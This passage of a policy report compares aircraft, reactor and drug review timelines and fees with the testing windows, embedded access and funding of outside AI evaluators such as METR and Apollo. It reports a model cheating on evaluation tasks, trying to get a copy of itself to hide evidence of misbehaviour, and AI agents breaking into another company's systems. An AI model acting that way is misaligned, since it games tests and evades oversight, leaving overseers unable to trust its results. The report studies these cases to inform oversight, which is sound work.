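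Some of this evidence has little to do with the review of MCAS. The countdown clock counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight rather than to the FAA's decision. The best-known warning about production pressure came from Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor who wrote in 2018 that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. He was describing the assembly line more than a year after certification, so his account can't explain what reviewers missed in 2016.

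Nearly a year passed between the redesign and certification, which also suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of calendar time. Another year would have made little difference if FAA engineers were still reading about the old version. More working hours might have helped if someone had used them to ask Boeing what had changed since the last set of documents.

Investigators disagree somewhat about delegation. The House committee's staff call it excessive and say it eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation regulators delegate, and concludes that this doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, which the FAA did not do in this case. The panel thought that a staff shortage "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the plane, and some of those involved had little experience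 of its key technical features.

The panel's view seems better supported, because the same system had certified many safe aircraft. But it is less reassuring than it appears, since an agency with 25 engineers and project managers will delegate most of the work whatever its policy and have few people left to oversee it. The Department of Transportation OIG found in its 2021 audit that engineers in the Boeing office struggled to balance certification work with oversight, and that Boeing's side of the system did not ensure adequate independence.

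Boeing also had a motive to play down MCAS that didn't depend on any deadline. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

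Boeing did not exactly withhold everything the FAA didn't know. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that Boeing filed no certification documents on the 2016 change. But the FAA's test pilots knew of it, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff while minimising its significance. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general they were unaware of it. Even Michael Teal, the Boeing chief project engineer who approved the redesign, said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

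So the MAX is weak evidence that a tight schedule alone makes a review shallow, and stronger evidence that extra time does not help reviewers who have an outdated description of the product. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA learn of design changes and assumptions throughout development, and that it consider adding steps that send a changed design back through the safety analysis. A review clock could support this if a major change restarted it. The FDA's extension for major amendments is somewhat similar, but it depends on the company submitting the new material.

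The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. By June 2026, two remained open, including one to update the rule on how fully a new version of an old aircraft must meet current standards.

### A deadline for the manufacturer

Under that rule, the FAA had excused the MAX from part of its current standard for crew alerts. Most newly designed airliners since 1982 have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA agreed. The House committee's staff think that such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

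Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing was still seeking approval for two more versions of the plane, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and neither had such a system.

The applicant had to meet the cut-off, but whether it did depended on when the FAA finished its review. If reviewers asked for another round of analysis and the date passed, Boeing would have to redesign the flight deck or abandon the aircraft. A law written to strengthen certification had therefore given the FAA's reviewers a reason to hurry, with much more at stake than when the FDA faces a goal date. Congress could have avoided this by making the rule depend on when a manufacturer applied.

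Boeing warned in 2022 that it might cancel the MAX 10, and argued that pilots would be less safe switching between 737s with different alerting systems. Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed any change to the law. That December, Congress exempted the pending applications in a large spending bill. In return, it required an additional calculated source for the angle whose faulty readings had triggered MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must fit both to MAX aircraft already in service within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10.

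Congress did not enforce the deadline because doing so would have punished airlines and workers along with Boeing. Boeing presumably knew that Congress would be reluctant to do this. A threat to end a whole aircraft programme is less believable than a threat of a modest penalty, so Boeing had less reason to prepare for it.

Without the cut-off, the FAA continued its review, and at the start of 2026 it had certified neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10. Boeing, which in 2017 had planned to introduce the MAX 10 in 2020, was expecting both approvals in 2026. Part of the delay came from an engine de-icing system that could overheat. Boeing had asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant safety standards while it worked on a fix, but withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. If the 2022 date had remained in force, the FAA would have had to approve the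 planes before the problem was resolved or lose the power to approve them as designed. But the delay has also postponed safety improvements to existing planes, because the three-year period for making them begins only when the MAX 10 is approved.

### Reactor licences and capped fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on an application. In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump blamed this arrangement for "prolonged timelines that maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development".

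An agency that bills by the hour has less reason to finish quickly, but the order offers little evidence that the NRC prolonged reviews for the money. It notes that the United States authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that the NRC has authorised only a fraction as many since. Only two of those later reactors have entered commercial operation. This last figure weakens the argument, because an authorised reactor that never runs must have met some obstacle other than the licence.

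The order directs the NRC to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. These are maximums, and the NRC should set shorter limits where it can. The clock starts at the first required step and may stop only for the applicant's failures. The clock keeps running if reviewers find a hard problem that is nobody's fault. The order doesn't grant a licence automatically when time runs out, but it requires that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to complete the process successfully in the time allowed.

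Unusually, the deadlines "shall be enforced by fixed caps on the NRC's recovery of hourly fees". The order doesn't specify how to set the caps, and their effect on the depth of review will depend on those details.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NRC charges $300 an hour and expects a review to take 50,000 hours, for a total of $15 million. In month 12, an engineer finds a possible weakness in the cooling system that would take another 10,000 hours to investigate. Under hourly billing with no cap, the applicant pays $3 million more. If the NRC has capped the bill at $15 million, it can't charge for the investigation, even if it could finish well before the 18-month deadline. The NRC then has to take the money from other work, persuade the applicant to do the analysis, refuse the licence or accept the uncertainty.

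A cap of this kind limits the depth of a review by limiting its budget. An agency can often meet a calendar deadline by adding staff instead of doing less work, but that doesn't help under a cap, because extra staff use up the paid hours sooner. The cap also affects difficult applications most, since a simple design may never reach the limit. The FDA's application fee is fixed too, but it goes into a pool, so a reviewer who needs twice the usual hours for one drug can draw on the fees paid for others.

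The NRC could instead write the cap so that billing stops at the deadline. It could then charge for all 60,000 hours if it finished by month 18. This would penalize lateness without limiting how thorough an on-time review can be. But the agency would still lose money if it continued an investigation past the deadline, even for good reasons.

A limit on hours does less harm if reviewers would have wasted the hours they lose, but it doesn't determine which work they drop. When the patent examiners in Frakes and Wasserman's study lost hours, the work they dropped was not the least valuable part of the job. This weakens an argument that supporters of the order could make, that the NRC spends too long on remote risks and a cap would make it choose the important questions.

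Other parts of the order also reduce scrutiny. It cuts the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts to the legal minimum and restricts its licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. For designs that the defence or energy department has already tested, reviewers should look only at risks from the new use. The order calls for staff cuts, though it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. It also calls for radiation limits to be reconsidered. With so much changing at once, researchers will find it as hard to isolate the effect of the deadlines as they did with the FDA after 1992.

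The NRC has been rewriting its regulations since then, in what Power Magazine describes as the largest redesign in nearly 50 years. It has also worked faster under its existing rules. In December 2025, it completed the safety evaluation for a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. That application was for permission to build the reactor, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate it. No cap on fees was in force when the NRC completed the evaluation. The order gives the agency until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rules, including the caps.

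## How long AI evaluators get, and whether fixed deadlines would help

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, such as the newest version of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing one, the developer may let outside organisations test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives the people in charge of it. These third-party evaluators include the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The developer decides when evaluators can start using the model and when to release it. The time evaluators get with the model before release is called the access window.

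### From three days to three weeks

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access windows that developers and evaluators had made public by April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures could be wrong.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time | Remarks by the evaluator or developer |
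|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR did most of the work "in a single week" |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR tested an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | METR had "only three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | – |
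| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Apollo gave no formal assessment, because new experiments would take too long |
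| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days | SecureBio tested two versions |

Developers have released newer models since those in the 2024 and 2025 rows. The two figures for o3 are consistent if OpenAI counted working days.

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks by that summer. The 2026 windows in the table are shorter, and some major releases that year still came after very short tests. But the table doesn't show that windows are shrinking, because the 2026 tests involve other evaluators and miclchen could list only tests whose length someone had published.

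Most of the published evaluation windows come with no account of what the evaluator had to leave out. The clearest exception is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to the public than reporting no problems from tests that Apollo didn't trust.

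The gap between first access and launch can also overstate the time available for testing. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the launch, but it would have needed to finish testing before the launch for its findings to affect the release.

### Where the time goes

An evaluator first has to connect the model to a harness, software that lets the model run programs and work through a task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for outside assessors, which presumably saved some of this work.

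The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with another, or with a better tool for searching files. The evaluator changes the setup, runs the tasks again and examines the results.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a program crash, a right answer in the wrong format, or a safety filter that blocks the reply. If the evaluator counts these failures as evidence that the model lacks the ability, the model looks safer than it is. Someone has to check the failed attempts one by one to find these cases, then fix the cause and repeat the test.

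Long tasks slow evaluation down. An evaluator can run many attempts at once if the developer provides enough capacity, but if a single attempt takes ten hours, she still has to wait ten hours to see how it ends. She may lose a day to a setup mistake before she notices it.

She also has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, because a success can be spurious too. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the result was about 11 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

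METR doesn't blame this on a lack of time, and its report doesn't give the number of days METR had for the evaluation. More time would have helped only if METR had used it to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

Finally, the model may change while the evaluator is working. Developers hand over a checkpoint, a version saved at some point in training, and often keep improving the model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. ARC said it would need to test the final version, and do its own additional training of the model, before anyone could judge the risks reliably.

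Suppose, using invented numbers, that setup takes two working days, the first full run and its transcripts take three, repeating the main tests on the final checkpoint takes two, and writing the report takes two. That is nine working days without any elicitation. If each round of elicitation takes two days, a window of 15 working days leaves room for three rounds, and a window of 20 leaves room for five. So a third more time allows two-thirds more elicitation. A one-week window is too short even for the basic work.

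More staff would shorten some of these steps. Ten people can read far more transcripts than two, and software can rerun finished tests on a new checkpoint with little supervision. Evaluators can also prepare the setup in advance if the developer keeps the same interface between models. Elicitation is harder to speed up, because each round depends on what the evaluator learned from the last one. Inventing a new kind of experiment, as Apollo would have had to do, is even harder to speed up.

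Other AI models can help read transcripts, but an evaluator should choose the model carefully. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Twenty working days

Time is only one limit on an evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish it from access to the model and from information about it, such as its training data and the developer's own test results. They describe three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access also gives her a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets her train it further on her own data. White-box access gives her access to all of the model's internal calculations.

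One proposal is to give evaluators black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access and substantial information for large jumps in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result.

Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer in 1 percent of its replies. An evaluator with black-box access needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If she can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, she may be able to calculate that rate directly. Some faults, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, are very hard to find with black-box access, however much time she has. Extra documents, though, help little if she has no time to read them.

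Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They base this on what the work involves, and it fits the steps above, but they don't compare what evaluators found in one week and in four. They also assume a fixed number of staff, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work. We therefore can't tell from their argument whether a larger team could do as well in less time.

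Evaluators could collect better evidence with little extra effort. If they recorded the day they made each finding and kept testing a few models after release, they would see how much a one-week window misses.

The best-known standard for testing time is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can choose to sign. In the passage that miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This wording is weaker than a requirement, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe it as one. A developer could argue that its model is an exception, or an evaluator that 20 days is too few for a particular test. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

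GPT-5 is the only model in the table that clearly had enough time between first access and release. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left 20 working days if both sides used all of them. METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, after three weeks.

### Whom a deadline would restrain

Unlike the FDA, most AI evaluators can't keep a product off the market. METR asks readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI could have released the model even if METR had wanted another month. A maximum of 20 working days for evaluation would therefore not speed up releases.

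In AI testing, the developer chooses the launch date and gains from an early one, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. That is a reason to protect the evaluator's time. The usual case for deadlines also assumes something closer to the opposite imbalance, in which reviewers care too little about the downsides of delay.

A fixed deadline also works better when both sides know what the review involves, as a drug company and the FDA usually do by the time the company applies. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A single period for all evaluations would be more than long enough to rerun an established biology test but too short to invent the experiments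 that Apollo wanted.

A maximum review time would make more sense if a government let evaluators hold up a release. Developers could then reasonably fear endless testing, and it would matter a great deal what happened if the deadline passed without a decision. If the developer could then launch the model, the evaluator would have to keep finding objections in time, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If the launch still had to wait for a decision, the deadline would mainly press the evaluator's managers to provide enough staff.

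### Rules that would protect testing time

A guaranteed minimum window deals more directly with the present shortage. As in the earlier detection example, it would help most with flaws that are moderately hard to find. The minimum would have to count only days when evaluators have working access to a near-final model. Otherwise a developer could use up half the window on a faulty connection or an old checkpoint.

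Developers have a reasonable case for predictable schedules because they have to reserve computing capacity, prepare customers and assign engineers to support the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that long evaluations tie up a developer's staff and may delay releases. A developer that waits while its competitors don't may also lose business. Developers couldn't plan if evaluators could keep asking for more time until they were satisfied. Since most access is voluntary, developers might then stop inviting them.

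Developers can plan around a window of any known length, so predictability doesn't justify a short one. A known minimum would also help evaluators plan, because they could reserve staff before the model arrived. The launch delay might be well under four weeks, since a developer can do other launch work at the same time. OpenAI seems to have managed a four-week window at least once, with GPT-5.

A 20-day minimum risks becoming the norm. A developer that might have offered six weeks can point out that 20 days meets the standard, which leaves the evaluator with one less argument for more time. This would matter little for ordinary pre-release tests, because nearly all the published windows are already shorter than 20 days. It would matter more if developers used a 20-day test of each model to justify cancelling longer investigations. If minor updates had a shorter minimum, a developer might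 also describe a major release as a minor update.

Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. METR's attempt at regular assessments of several companies shows how weak a voluntary process can be. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time. At the least, evaluators should be free to publish how long they had, so that a short window would cause the developer some embarrassment.

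Restarting the review window whenever the model changes would prevent the problem the FAA had with the 737 MAX, where reviewers relied on an outdated description of MCAS. But a developer that fixed a flaw on day 15 of 20 would then have to wait another 20 days, so it might postpone the fix until after the launch. A better rule would guarantee the evaluator the final version for the last five days of the window. A fix made by day 15 would cause no delay, and a later one would delay the launch by a few days. Five days would be enough to repeat existing tests after a small change, but a full restart would be fairer after a major one, such as more training that gives the model new abilities.

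An extension for surprise findings would help with the few evaluations in which time matters most. Suppose an evaluator sees a model hide a mistake from its user on day 18, and can't tell whether this was an accident or a habit. Without an extension, she has to report an unchecked suspicion. She should be able to start the extension herself, unlike an FDA reviewer, whose extensions depend on new material from the company or, under PDUFA VIII, on problems at a factory. To prevent abuse, the rule could allow one extension of ten working days and require a written reason.

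A voluntary arrangement already lets evaluators publish their requests for more access, though not for more time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If evaluators could also publish requests for more time, a developer could still launch on schedule, but the public would know that the evaluators had wanted longer.

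Evaluators could also keep testing after release. They would need to keep their special access, because an ordinary customer's account has safety filters that can hide what the model is able to do and usage limits that can prevent them from running enough tests. The FDA's many overdue follow-up studies show how easily a promise to answer questions later can lapse, so the developer and evaluator should agree on dates and resources before launch.

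If tests after release go badly, a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers much faster than a drug company can recall tablets. For these models, testing after release is therefore a reasonable supplement to earlier testing. It is a poor substitute for earlier testing when people can download the model, because the developer can't recall those copies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a slower review can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A more serious warning would have come too late to affect the decisions Anthropic made that summer.

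### Evaluators inside the companies

A review window before public release leaves a gap, however long it is, because developers use new models internally before selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do serious damage during this period, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A longer wait before launch could increase the risk if the developer kept using the model internally.

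Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices and systems, can start earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access like that of its own employees. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic has gone further so far, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk. Its other evaluators have less access,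 and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involves four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour for six weeks from early December. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

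These arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She also objects that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from its original promise.

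Even the limited pilots give evaluators much more time than pre-release windows do. An embedded team also doesn't have to learn a new setup for every launch, and it can ask the engineers about recent changes.

The amount of work is still modest by the standards of drug review. METR's earlier assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 125 hours a month each, that is about 800 hours. Apollo's six people would work about 3,000 hours in four months if they were all full-time, while the FDA's average for a novel drug is 7,849 hours. The jobs are too different for the comparison to show how many hours AI evaluators need, but eleven weeks of access can involve fairly little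 work.

Anthropic agreed to the METR assessment before it made the September pledge, and one of its founders describes the two as separate in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them, a limit that longer access for evaluators wouldn't remove.

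Embedded projects also have end dates, which the developer and evaluator negotiate, and a developer may release a model before the final report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A team that finds a serious fault in its third month will understand it better than a team with only a week, but it will still depend on the developer to delay the launch. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the details.

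## Who pays AI evaluators, and whether developer funding would help

METR, the best-known outside evaluator of AI models, takes no money from the companies whose models it tests. It is funded mainly by donations from individuals and from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the grant was part of $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND, and METR's share was $17 million.

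METR also gets some public money. UK AISI is among its donors, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. The AI Office contract provides only a small part of METR's income.

METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder wrote in a forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it would take gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts stayed below half of its funding.

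However, METR does accept "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which amount to free use of their models. Tokens are the pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for use. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Other evaluators take payment from developers. The *Support Us* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic as a client for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. The list lets readers take into account that payment may have influenced a result, though it doesn't show whether it did.

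### What an evaluation costs

The clearest published figure comes from an investigation rather than a routine test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR examined what they had done. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's work used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

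The investigators presumably spent most of the credits on reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. At two minutes a message, one person would need over 2,300 hours to read the messages alone, which is about six eight-hour days for 49 people.

OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, and it also supplied the credits and the main tool, its own model. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR could have used its own money to pay for another company's model to do some of the reading, but OpenAI would still have had to let a competitor's system process its records.

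A thorough evaluation might take six experts four months at 125 hours a month each, or 3,000 hours in total. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, the labour would cost $600,000, and $400,000 of computing would bring the total to $1 million. Twenty such evaluations a year would cost $20 million, more than METR's whole share of the Audacious grant.

For a large developer, $1 million is a small expense. It is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which Illinois's new law classifies a frontier developer as large. It is also less than a quarter of the fee a drug company pays the FDA to review one application with clinical data. So developers could easily afford much deeper evaluations than donors now fund. It is harder to take their money without giving them influence over the results.

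### What the new laws require

In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws that will shape the market for AI audits. Both let the company under audit pay its auditor.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Fee to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The client | The audited company may, at market rates | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client | The audited company may, at a reasonable rate | Auditors pay for the registry |
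| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Developers share the state agency's administrative costs |

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, these organisations can charge the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must also report changes in their funding that bear on their independence. The agency can write rules for suspending an organisation whose conflicts of interest impair its judgement.

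The scheme is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, points out. An audited company can use its audit as evidence if someone sues it over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* reproduces earlier drafts that offered much stronger legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against such a lawsuit, and a later one would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

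Those drafts would have given developers strong reasons both to pay for evaluation and to look for a lenient certifier. California weakened both incentives by removing the legal protection. The drafts also let the state charge certifiers fees to cover its costs, but the final law has no such clause.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* limits the yearly registration fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the fee can't raise money for testing models. Auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can give a company a favorable report and join it soon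 after.

Of the two states, only Illinois requires developers to hire auditors. Its rule covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

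The audit checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework, though the law specifies topics it must cover, including the use of outside evaluators. A developer could therefore commit to very little testing and still be found fully compliant. The California laws have a similar limit, because they define audits as reviews of a company's internal controls, processes and systems. Such reviews are useful, but they are different from spending a month testing whether a company's model can help someone build a weapon.

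Illinois requires each large frontier developer, from January 2027, to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay its share of the responsible agency's administrative costs. This is the closest of the three laws to a pooled fee. The money funds the agency's paperwork and oversight rather than the audits, but the law establishes that a state can make frontier developers pay jointly for a public function. Expanding the fee to cover testing would be a smaller step than creating a new one.

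The European Union relies more on support in kind. Charnock and colleagues explain that developers who sign its Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators adequate resources, including time, access to the model and information about it. The EU also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. TNW reports that the panel can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, and that a warning lets the Commission use its investigative powers. But it is still unsettled who pays for the computing that a serious investigation needs.

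### Four ways to pay for evaluation

Developers can hire evaluators directly, as Illinois requires for audits. This arrangement is quick to set up, and the budget grows with the number of developers. Its weakness is that the evaluator may want to be hired again.

Developers could instead pay a fee to a public body that tests models itself. This would be the nearest equivalent of the FDA's user fees. A developer could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, but the public body would depend on the industry as a whole for funding. It would also have to hire its own experts at government salaries, unless lawmakers let it pay more.

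In a third arrangement, developers would pay into a pool and a public body would assign outside evaluators. METR, Apollo and others could then do the testing without negotiating a price with the developer. The pool could also pay for computing and keep a team available for investigations such as the one into the Hugging Face attack. This would work only if the public body had enough qualified teams to choose from and could tell good teams from bad ones.

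Evaluators funded by taxes or donations don't need payment from developers. UK AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing team with tax money. But the budget doesn't automatically grow when developers release more models. The FAA had this problem with aircraft, because a large new application brought it no extra money to hire engineers.

If developers pay into a pool, the basis of the charge will affect how both evaluators and developers behave. The patent office favoured profitable patents because it collected much of its income only after granting them. A charge on each model released would create a similar problem, because an evaluator that delayed a release would delay its own income. It would also tempt developers to describe major releases as minor updates to avoid paying.

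A charge on the previous year's revenue would avoid both problems. If developers had combined revenue of $50 billion, again an invented figure, a rate of 0.1 percent would raise $50 million. A developer would owe the same amount whether evaluators praised its model or advised against releasing it. The main drawback is that a new company with little revenue could train a dangerous model and pay almost nothing, so the pool would have to cover its evaluation.

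### What more money would buy

The case for charging developers depends first on whether a lack of money limits evaluations. Barnes gives some evidence that it does, writing that fundraising partly constrains METR's hiring, especially because pay at AI companies has risen sharply. An evaluator that can't match those salaries will lose people to the companies it evaluates.

But money isn't the only constraint. In an older statement about its role, METR said that whether it expanded its evaluation work would depend on several things, including whether governments required access, whether companies wanted to cooperate, and whether it could hire the right people without neglecting its research. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist.

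If experts are scarce, a sudden increase in funding may mostly raise their pay. Suppose 100 people can do this work and earn $300,000 each, for a total of $30 million. If funding rises by 50 percent, to $45 million, but only ten more qualified people are available, staff grows by 10 percent and average pay rises to about $409,000.

The result should improve over several years, as higher pay attracts security researchers, biologists and software engineers from other fields. Steady funding would help more than a large one-off grant, because people are more likely to retrain for a job they expect to last. Developers could still bid for the same people, so evaluators might need to offer something besides pay, such as freedom to publish.

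Money also can't extend an access window. Apollo had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger budget would not have given it time to invent and test new experiments in that period. With more money in earlier months, though, it might have had more experiments ready. Funding can pay for preparation, for spare staff when two developers release models in the same week, and for testing after release.

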